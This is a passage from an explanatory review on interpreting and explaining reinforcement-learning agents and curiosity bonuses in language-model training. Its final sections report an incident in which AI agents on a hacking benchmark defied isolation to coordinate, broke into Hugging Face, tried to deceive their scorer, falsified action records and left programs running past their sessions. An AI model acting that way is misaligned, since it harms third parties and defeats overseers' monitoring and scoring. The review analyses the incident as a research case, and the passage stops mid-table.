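Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and found they could read its plans directly. They examined all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", many of which represent a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. The plan is spread over many channels, but most of them can be interpreted individually.

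The researchers then erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased it from 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

Editing the channels also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing with the earlier probes, raising the success rate for the agent's own direction from 20.7% to 53.2%. The probes had given some weight to channels that varied with the plan but did not affect it, which helps explain why a probe that reads a fact well can still be poor at changing behaviour. The 2025 study also found that the channels for the agent's own movement matter only when it isn't pushing a box. That may be one reason editing the agent's route worked well in the levels Bush and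 colleagues built but badly in ordinary ones.

Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the weights between them. Some of these weights extend a planned route by one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, the same weights carry a negative signal back along it, which weakens the route and lets a different one replace it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

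The researchers also found that the agent usually takes shorter routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. Although the agent loses points for every step, it doesn't compare the lengths of routes, and its path channels don't record them. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An explanation based on the reward would predict the agent's usual choice but not this exception.

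*Sokoban* is a favourable case for interpretation because the network's channels have the same layout as the board, but the researchers could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

### Chess ideas without names

The *Sokoban* researchers knew what they were looking for, but a network may also have learned something that people have no name for, and then nobody can label examples to train a probe. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human.

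They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the network's activity in the continuation it chose with the activity in worse ones, and looked for a pattern v that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

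Here z⁺ is the activity in the chosen continuation and z⁻ the activity in a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps the pattern simple. The researchers reversed the inequality to find patterns that AlphaZero avoided.

Many of the resulting patterns applied to only one position or matched ideas that people already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested them in two ways:

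- Can another network learn the idea? They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the pattern, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the patterns.
- Is the idea new to people? They kept a pattern only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games than from its activity in human games. This removed another 27.1%.

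Out of every 1,000 patterns, about 17 would pass both tests.

The researchers also tested whether such patterns influence AlphaZero's moves. Strengthening a pattern in the network's activity could help it solve puzzles that depended on the same idea. But they tested only ideas that people had already labelled, so the experiment supports the method in general without showing that AlphaZero uses each of the new patterns.

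Four grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, then tried to learn the new ideas. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, though one gained only a single correct answer. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the ideas themselves and how much from practice or easier puzzles, because the puzzles varied in difficulty and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison when they taught networks, and random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less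 than positions chosen to show an idea.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero played a good move that looked like a wasted one. It moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, planning to retreat to a square the bishop could have reached at once. The detour tempted the opponent to advance the pawn, which left a weakness near the king. In one continuation, this weakness made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for AlphaZero. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the final square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this idea at first, and two out of four later.

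Another idea involved gaining space even when that meant giving up material. A grandmaster found the right move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one, because the opponent could try to keep its extra material. Schut and colleagues could describe the idea only loosely, by relating it to known ones such as active rooks and king safety. They suggest people might need more examples to learn it.

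### When the reward keeps changing

A curiosity bonus would make these methods harder to use. The proof for belief maps, for example, assumes that the reward for each state and action is fixed. Suppose an agent's Q-value for a corridor still includes a bonus of 4 from an early visit, but the bonus has since fallen to 0.5. Multiplying one expected visit by the current bonus gives 0.5, which no longer matches the Q-value.

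A designer could solve this by keeping a second map that records rewards instead of visits. Where the belief map adds a 1 at each update, the second map would add the reward the agent had just received. By the same reasoning as in the original proof, its entries would always add up to the Q-value, even if the bonus changed. It would show which places had contributed to the value, while the belief map shows how often the agent expects to visit them.

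A curious agent's goal would also be harder to find inside its network. Mini and colleagues could move the cheese and see which channels followed it. Researchers can't move novelty in the same way, because a skull looks the same on the hundredth encounter as on the first. The RND agent's policy receives the screen but not the novelty bonus. Inside the policy network, we might find a response to skulls that developed while they were still novel, rather than a response to novelty itself. The agent's behaviour in training would fit both, as it did with the cheese and the corner.

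To separate them, researchers would have to follow the network as the bonus faded. Bush and colleagues did something similar with their *Sokoban* agent. They saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each copy. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans could be decoded well with the probes.

Researchers studying a curious agent would also need saved copies of the forward model or RND predictor, as with the simulated robot arm. They would need to pause training during tests like those of Atrey and colleagues, which assume that the network stays the same while the game changes. If an old probe stopped working on a new copy, they would have to train a new probe before concluding that the agent had lost interest in something, because the network might now represent it differently.

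## Experiments in explaining agents to people

Researchers can test an explanation of a maze agent or a *Sokoban* player by editing its network or its game. People who only use an agent usually can't do that, but they can check whether an explanation helps them predict what the agent will do. Most agents in the experiments that tested explanations by prediction had no curiosity bonus.

### Clips from an agent's history

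Watching whole games is a slow way to learn what an agent can do. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that picks out a few short clips instead. It uses records the agent keeps as it learns: how often it has been in each state, what it did there, where that led and how much value it expected. The system looks for several kinds of moment, called interestingness elements:

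- Frequent and infrequent situations are the states the agent has visited most and least.
- In certain situations, the agent nearly always takes the same action. In uncertain ones, it takes many different actions.
- A maximum is a state the agent values at least as highly as any state it has gone to next. A minimum is the opposite.
- A likely sequence is the agent's most probable route from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how it typically gets out of difficulty.

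The system measures uncertainty by how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N

Here p is the share of visits on which the agent took a given action, and N is the number of possible actions. For an agent with four actions that has visited a state 100 times, the results are:

| Up | Down | Left | Right | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
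| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |

The records include training so that they capture situations the agent found hard to learn. But this can make an agent look more hesitant than it is. If, in some state, it tried each action 25 times in training and then went up all 100 times in testing, the combined evenness would be 0.77. A curious agent would probably have many such states, because its preferences change as it trains.

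Sequeira and Gervasio tested the clips with three agents that played *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. The second reached level 2. It could see cars from so far away that it became very cautious and lost most of its lives by running out of moves. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it could gain by crossing. It stayed out of the water and never got past level 1.

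The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. They called the agents "players" so that people would think they were human. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of selection, with the three players side by side, and judged how far each could get, how much help it needed, where it spent most of its time and where it needed practice. The researchers then compared these judgments with the game records. In this table, 0 means that people judged the differences between the agents correctly, and 1 is the largest possible error:

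| Clips shown | Error about reaching high levels | Error about needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One likely sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of minima misled people because they made all the agents seem to fail equally. People who saw clips of frequent situations identified perfectly which agents could reach high levels, but were very poor at identifying which ones needed help. Showing one clip of each kind also worked badly and left people least confident in their answers. One clip of a single sequence worked much better.

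People thought the agent that avoided water needed practice everywhere. The study measured the need for practice by deaths in each region, but this agent never died in the river because it never went in. Someone who correctly identified the river as its problem would have given an answer that didn't match this measure. The study didn't ask people to predict an agent's next move, so it doesn't show whether clips help with that.

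### Fourteen predictions

Anderson and colleagues asked 124 participants to watch an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game and predict its choices. None of the participants had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. At each of 14 decision points, the tank had to attack one of four objects. The agent kept separate value estimates for six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

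One group saw these estimates as bars, another saw saliency maps of what influenced the estimates, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The bars seem to have helped more than the maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

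The bars also showed that the agent wrongly expected large penalties for damaging friendly forts when it was attacking enemies and would not go on to hit a friend. It had learned its estimates while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and the estimates still included those attacks after exploration had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this error, and all of them had seen the bars. Estimates learned from a curiosity bonus can likewise persist after the bonus is removed.

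But the explanations did not improve predictions overall. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group got better with experience. At four points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could not have helped much. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, every group did no better than random guessing.

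At three other points, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these points, people could predict the agent's action with the simple rule that it would attack the enemy with the least health. People with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

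Someone can therefore learn to describe an agent's aims and still fail to predict its next move. With only 14 decisions, participants may not have had enough practice to connect the agent's aims to its moves. If the agent were curious, what they learned would also become outdated, because the bar for novelty would shrink each time the agent returned to the same place.

### An agent that names its next goal

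A saliency map explains how an agent reacted to what it saw. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, argue that everyday users also need other explanations, such as what the agent is currently trying to achieve. One way to provide this is to build an agent that must choose a goal before it acts.

van Rossum, Feinberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach to Curiosity and Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Interpretable Sub-Goals*, built a curious agent of this kind. The agent sees part of a maze as a grid of squares. One network picks a square and the object that should be there, and a second network, the navigator, chooses moves to bring this about. When the navigator succeeds or runs out of time, the first network can set a new sub-goal.

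In one maze, the agent had to get through a locked door. Its first sub-goal was for its own square to contain the yellow key, which means picking up the key. Five steps later, the sub-goal was for the square in front of it to contain the door. After another five steps, it was for its own square to contain the exit. An observer who can read these sub-goals knows why the agent starts by walking away from the exit.

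The training encourages the agent to choose sub-goals that match what it is really doing. When the agent earns a task reward, the network that sets the sub-goals receives this share of it:

(v + b) / (1 + b)

Here v is 1 if the agent has just achieved its sub-goal and 0 if it hasn't, and b is a number the designer picks. With b = 0.5, reaching the exit while pursuing some other sub-goal earns a third of the reward.

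Like that of Jarrett and colleagues, the agent's curiosity reward depends on how badly the agent reconstructs an observation after seeing it. In the largest maze (10 by 10 squares), the agent scored 0.92, compared with 0.82 for random network distillation and zero for an agent without intrinsic reward. In the three smaller mazes, the agent without intrinsic reward did best.

van Rossum and colleagues say that users will understand how and why the agent made its decisions, and will trust it more. They did not test this on users. The sub-goals also explain only part of the behaviour, because the navigator receives the curiosity reward as well as a reward for reaching the sub-goal. If it made a detour to look at something unfamiliar, the sub-goal would still read "pick up the key". And although we can read which sub-goal the first network has chosen, we can't read why it chose it.

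A simple experiment could measure how much seeing an agent's sub-goals helps people predict its moves. One group would see the agent's current sub-goal, a second would see none, and a third would see a sub-goal from a different moment. Everyone would then predict the agent's next few moves. The third group's results would show whether people were using the content of the sub-goal or were just reassured by having one.

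### Looking for one answer and then stopping

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for returning to an unfamiliar situation until the bonus fades. In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) point out that human curiosity often works differently. Someone who sees the beginning of a message on a mug turns it round, reads the rest and loses interest, rather than staring at the side they saw first.

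One agent was built with three properties of specific curiosity. It goes directly to where it expects to find an answer, stops once it has found it, and learns to seek out situations that make it curious, as people do when they pick up a puzzle.

The agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid and never receives reward from its environment. When it reaches the centre, a built-in module makes it curious and picks one of nine squares near the top as the place where it will find the answer. A temporary value function then guides it there. This function is zero at that square and negative elsewhere, and the agent discards it on arrival.

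A second value function, V, lasts for the agent's whole life. The agent updates it in proportion to

δ = R + γV(x′) − [V(x) + V_curious(x)]

where x is the agent's current square, x′ is the next one, R is the reward and V_curious is the temporary function. Suppose V is still zero everywhere and V_curious is −4 at the centre. Since R is also zero, δ is 0 − (0 − 4) = 4, so the centre becomes more valuable. At the target, V_curious is zero, so δ is zero and the target gains nothing. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the agent came to value the centre most and learned an increasingly direct route back to it, while the targets gained little value.

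This behaviour should be easier to follow than the effects of a permanent novelty bonus. Every target is four moves from the centre, so an observer who knows the target can predict when the agent will arrive and stop looking. With a novelty bonus, the observer would also need to know the agent's history.

But the observer needs to know the target. If the agent doesn't display it, all nine squares are equally likely to be the target when the agent sets out from the centre. Although the agent stops looking for each answer, it never loses interest in questions and keeps going back to the centre, where the module sets it a new random target each time. Someone who saw only these returns might think the agent was stuck, like an agent that keeps changing the channel on a television.

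Ady and colleagues tested the agent's behaviour but did not ask people to predict it, so its advantage for observers remains a hypothesis. They also left the module to handle the hardest part, recognising what the agent doesn't know and working out where to find the answer. A complete agent would have to make those judgments itself, and an observer would also need to understand them to follow what it does.

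### Explanations for the designer

Designers can use an explanation even if it would mean nothing to other people, and they can judge it by whether it helps them improve the system. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to protect a simulated computer network from two automated intruders. One intruder knew the network's layout and headed almost straight for the most important machine, while the other had to explore first.

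Before designing the defence, the researchers recorded and graphed what each intruder did. The graph showed that the two behaved differently within their first four steps. They wrote a simple rule based on this difference, and the rule identified the intruder correctly in every test. Over the same four steps, the earlier system, which had learned by itself to tell the intruders apart, correctly identified the direct intruder 76.8% of the time and never correctly identified the exploring one.

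The defence could then hand control to an agent trained against that intruder. Curiosity helped in training against the direct intruder but not against the exploring one. Foley and colleagues suggest that an exploring intruder already forces the defender to deal with many situations, while a defender that always faces the same attack may learn too narrow a response.

However, curiosity did not make the defenders good at handling unfamiliar opponents. One curious defender had an average penalty of 13 points against the direct intruder it had trained with, but 270 against the exploring intruder. A defender that trained with the exploring intruder, without curiosity, had penalties of 18 and 25 against the two intruders. Training against an opponent with more varied behavior may therefore have mattered more than the curiosity bonus, although the two defenders also had different networks.

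To check whether the trained agents were defending the network or exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the researchers hid one kind of information at a time and measured the effect. When the defender trained against the exploring intruder could no longer see which machines the intruder controlled, its average penalty rose from about 18 to 781. A second method, which divides the credit for each decision among the agent's inputs, also ranked this information as the most important.

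This shows that the defender relied on sensible information, but not whether it had the intended aim. The score depended on which machines the intruder controlled, so an agent that exploited the scoring would probably need that information too. To tell the two aims apart, the designers would have to build a situation where protecting the network and improving the score required different actions.

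### Satisfied people and accurate people

Many studies ask people whether they like an explanation or trust the agent. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants' average ratings were 4.50 for how satisfying the explanations were, 4.00 for how able they felt to anticipate the agents' next moves, and 4.75 for how consistent the explanations were with the agents' strategies. The paper takes these ratings as a sign of strong trust. But an explanation could make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions more accurate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has separate hypotheses for satisfaction, trust and recognising why an agent failed.

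In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured both predictions and preferences. Their method trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate an agent. A language model then turns the answers that led to a particular action into a written explanation. Twenty-nine university students watched agents in a simulated search and rescue mission and predicted the next action before and after reading an explanation.

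The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model wrote from a record of the agent's moves. People therefore seem to have predicted worse with the explanations based on the record than with no explanation, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

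When participants compared the two kinds of explanation, they showed no significant preference for the one that helped them. In interviews, some recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much as the other one, or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

One agent in the study could easily pass for a curious one, but its designers had programmed it to visit every room before clearing any rubble. Another agent cleared rubble as soon as it found it. The researchers picked situations where both agents would make the same move, and asked the language model GPT-4 to explain the exploring agent. From a record of the agent's moves, GPT-4 identified its strategy in none of 20 cases, because it interpreted the moves as attempts to clear rubble. With the decision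 tree, it succeeded in 90% of cases. A language model asked to explain the skull-jumping agent might similarly invent a reason connected with points.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how wrong an explanation has to be before it harms predictions. Their 200 participants tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines on a graph. The AI was a classifier, not a learning agent, but this let the researchers control exactly how correct each explanation was. Each explanation highlighted the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. The highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

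Participants predicted the AI less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, whereas with the tank, people described the agent better without predicting it better.

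People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In practice, users can't check whether an explanation is fully correct, so they can't know when to trust their sense of understanding. Baer and colleagues note that explanations made after training rarely capture all of a model's reasoning. To find out whether such an explanation works, a designer therefore needs to count users' correct predictions as well as collect their ratings.

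## Language models: curiosity bonuses and unrequested information-seeking

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so people have something like an explanation without having to build one afterwards. Some researchers now train these models with curiosity bonuses. Other models gather information that nobody asked for, though they aren't known to have been trained with such a bonus. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how a test would score them.

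### Why a model's attempts become alike

Many language models learn mathematics from problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

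Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one attempt out of four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, like a maze agent that never finds the goal.

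Two right answers get the same advantage, even if one uses a routine approach and the other an approach the model has rarely tried. The routine approach comes up more often, so training strengthens it more often. As a result, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *CDE*, the model settles on a narrow range of solutions too early, and the entropy of its output collapses.

### What counts as new in a text

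A model almost never writes the same long solution twice, so counting exact repeats would make almost every solution look new. Dai and colleagues first tried counting similar solutions instead. They turned each solution into a list of numbers meant to capture its content, sorted the lists into cells and counted how many fell into each cell. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether counts or prediction errors capture meaningful novelty in reasoning.

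Dai and colleagues instead measure how unlikely a solution was according to the model that wrote it. For a solution of T tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, given the problem and the text so far. This is the formula for surprise again, but it measures surprise at the model's own output rather than at what the world does next. If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, B is 0.11. At 70%, it is 0.36.

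A bonus like this can bring back the noisy-television problem, because a model can produce its own noise. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and an average surprise of 0.2. Adding ten words picked at random from a list of 1,000 raises B to 0.33 without adding an idea. Dai and colleagues warn that a model might learn to write improbable but poor answers, so they limit the bonus:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

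Here r is the reward from the checking program, κ sets the limit, α scales the bonus, and ω is a weight that can change during training. With invented settings of κ = 4 and α = ω = 1, the bonus can't exceed 0.25 when r is 1 or −1:

| Answer | B | r | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Right and unfamiliar | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
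| Wrong and unsure | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus raises the probability of unfamiliar right answers relatively more than that of familiar ones, and that among wrong answers it lowers the probability of those the model is confident in relatively more. The usual entropy bonus can't do this, because it is calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens and so is the same whichever token the model picks.

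The limit ensures that a wrong answer always has a negative reward, but GRPO can still give it a positive advantage. If a group has four wrong answers with total rewards of −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.8, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training then makes the two less confident mistakes more likely. This gives a model that keeps answering wrongly a way to shift towards other answers, but on the hardest problems a small bonus can determine the whole update.

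A second version of the method suits training algorithms that learn a value function. It trains several value estimates on different samples of the model's attempts and uses their standard deviation as the bonus. The estimates should disagree most about text unlike anything in the training data. In the experiments, disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on the training problems than on unfamiliar ones, as expected of a measure of novelty.

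### Small gains and better-placed confidence

Dai and colleagues tested both versions on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The comparison includes PPO, an older training algorithm that learns a value function. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| GRPO, surprise bonus with constant weight | 48.2% |
| GRPO, weight falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
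| GRPO, weight falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| GRPO, high weight and then a sudden drop | 50.6% |
| PPO | 46.5% |
| PPO, bonus from 16 value estimates | 48.6% |

A bonus that never faded gave no gain on average, and the entropy of the model's output kept fluctuating. The best schedule rewarded surprise strongly at first and then removed the bonus. Anyone who saw only the reward used at the end of training would not know the model had ever had a curiosity bonus, although its solutions might still show the effects.

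The best version of the surprise bonus produced a modest gain of about 2.5 percentage points, or less than one extra problem, on each of two recent papers from the AIME, a 30-problem competition for school students. The gain was larger when the model had several attempts at each problem. On the 2024 paper, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, which fits the idea that the bonus makes attempts more varied.

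The bonus also affected calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This difference shrank and then disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call "calibration collapse". With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training. Low confidence therefore remained a useful warning of errors, which may matter more than two points of accuracy to anyone trying to predict when the model will be wrong. The evidence comes from one small model solving mathematics problems, so larger models may behave differently.

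### Paying for unusual mistakes

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts random network distillation to text. The method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, measures the predictor network's error on the language model's solutions instead of on game screens.

If this error were calculated after every token, the network would get little training on long texts, so these would keep earning a bonus for being long. For example, one group of five solutions, with lengths from 253 to 701 tokens, would give the network 2,434 partial texts to learn from. All five solutions reach token 253, but only one continues past token 549. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the error once for each complete solution.

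They give the bonus only to wrong answers, and they add it after calculating the advantages. To see why the order matters, suppose a group has one right answer with a reward of 1, and three wrong answers with rewards of 0 and bonuses of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2. If the training program added the bonuses to the rewards first, the group's average would be 1.3, so the right answer would get a negative advantage and training would make it less likely. Adding the bonuses afterwards leaves the right answer's advantage at 1.73. But it also raises the advantage of the most unusual mistakes from −0.58 to 0.92, so training makes them more likely too, until the network has learned to recognise them.

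| Test | GRPO | GRPO with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Countdown-34 (reach a target with three or four numbers) | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Countdown-4 (reach a target with four numbers) | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 30.0% | 36.7% |

The bonus helped most on the harder tests, where groups with no right answer should be common. The 22.23% improvement that Gao and colleagues report on AIME is a relative gain, from 9 problems solved out of 30 to 11.

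The bonus also made the model's solutions longer, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of more complex reasoning. They observe that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, because a model usually stops once it has found the answer. A bonus given only for wrong answers will therefore go more often to long solutions, which could lengthen solutions even if the reasoning were no better. Comparing the lengths with those from a version that also gives the bonus for right answers would help separate the two explanations.

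These two methods reward a model for unusual reasoning about a given problem, not for finding out anything about the world. A language-model agent that can run programs and use a network has many more opportunities to look for information, and it may do so without any bonus.

### Agents that went looking for the scorer

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and obtain a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete this way.

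The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to leave messages on a shared server. By 13 July, these agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, getting in through exposed credentials and security flaws. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

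Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They began to look for a way to deceive this scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mistaken about how they would be scored. OpenAI's scorer didn't read their records, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who knew the real scoring rule would have expected them to submit and stop. Predicting what they did next required knowing their false belief about the rule.

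### How the investigators inferred a motive

In July, before this report appeared, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

They based this mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every reason it could find for joining:

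| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several labels. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other records for about 30%. These two reasons are hard to separate, because an agent could also study another agent's record to learn about scoring.

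Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels in detail and warn that some may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted an agent's own view of events uncritically, and other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. The sample also covers agents that joined when the attack was already well under way, so it is weaker evidence about why the attack began.

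Some separate evidence shows how it may have begun. The agent that prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials had found a restricted dataset on the site containing another model's attempts at a similar test. The agent's reasoning suggests that it expected the dataset to be useful. Most of the assignments that one leading coordinator gave out were also about making cheating look legitimate. This evidence agrees with the labels but isn't fully independent of them, because copies of the same two models wrote both the messages and the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled.

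### Score, information or curiosity

Reward-seeking explains much of this behaviour. The agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task, as the boat did when it circled for points instead of racing. Some learned to falsify the record of their own actions, which resembles using the delusion box, except that they were trying to change the scorer's observations rather than their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

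Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, because the results would help the group. Others set up programs to report on the scorer after their own run had ended, when they could no longer use the information. An agent interested only in its own score should not take risks for others. This behavior is partly explained by many volunteers' belief that they had already lost their chance by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, so the behavior may have come from both a learned habit of cooperating and the pursuit of a score.

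Instrumental information-seeking means gathering information because it helps with some other goal. Its value to the agent is

value of information = expected result after finding out − expected result of acting now

Suppose an agent thinks its flag has a 10% chance of passing, and that learning how the scorer works would raise this to 40%. The information is then worth 30 percentage points, and an agent with a large budget and an impossible task gives up almost nothing by looking for it. If the agent already knew its flag would pass, the information would be worth nothing.

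Some agents behaved as this formula suggests. One considered an experiment that would reveal more about the scorer and might help it cheat. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, so it removed the program it had set up and submitted its answer. A coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the target programs, but seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no connection. An agent that valued information for its own sake would have had less reason to stop in either case.

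An agent whose goal is a high score can also seek information as a means to that goal. It is harder to tell whether the agents were also drawn to information that had no clear use.

Training could produce such an attraction without a curiosity bonus. If looking around often helped agents finish their training tasks, training would have strengthened the habit, and the agents might continue it where it no longer helped. Similarly, agents trained where keys were scarce might come to value keys for their own sake and collect more than they could use.

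GPT-5.6 Sol gave 44 of the 100 agents the label "opportunistic exploration", but this doesn't clearly show a habit of this kind, because 97 of the 100 were labelled as interested in the scorer, including at least 41 of these 44. However, Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. An agent that became a leading coordinator wrote that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration". In the investigators' paraphrase, another agent decided to do something "for the intellectual value", though it added that this might help a peer. According to Fortune, a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack thought the agent was mapping out what it could do.

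Searching widely also makes sense when an agent doesn't know where the useful information is. The evidence therefore supports explaining the search mainly as an attempt to find information that would improve a score. A disposition resembling curiosity may have broadened the search, but nearly everything the investigators describe could have happened without one.

### Experiments that could decide

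Researchers could separate these explanations by running similar agents in a sealed simulation, with imitation systems in place of real ones, and changing one thing at a time. If each aim acted alone, it should lead to different behaviour:

| Change | Agent seeks the score | Agent seeks to do the task as set | Agent seeks information for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
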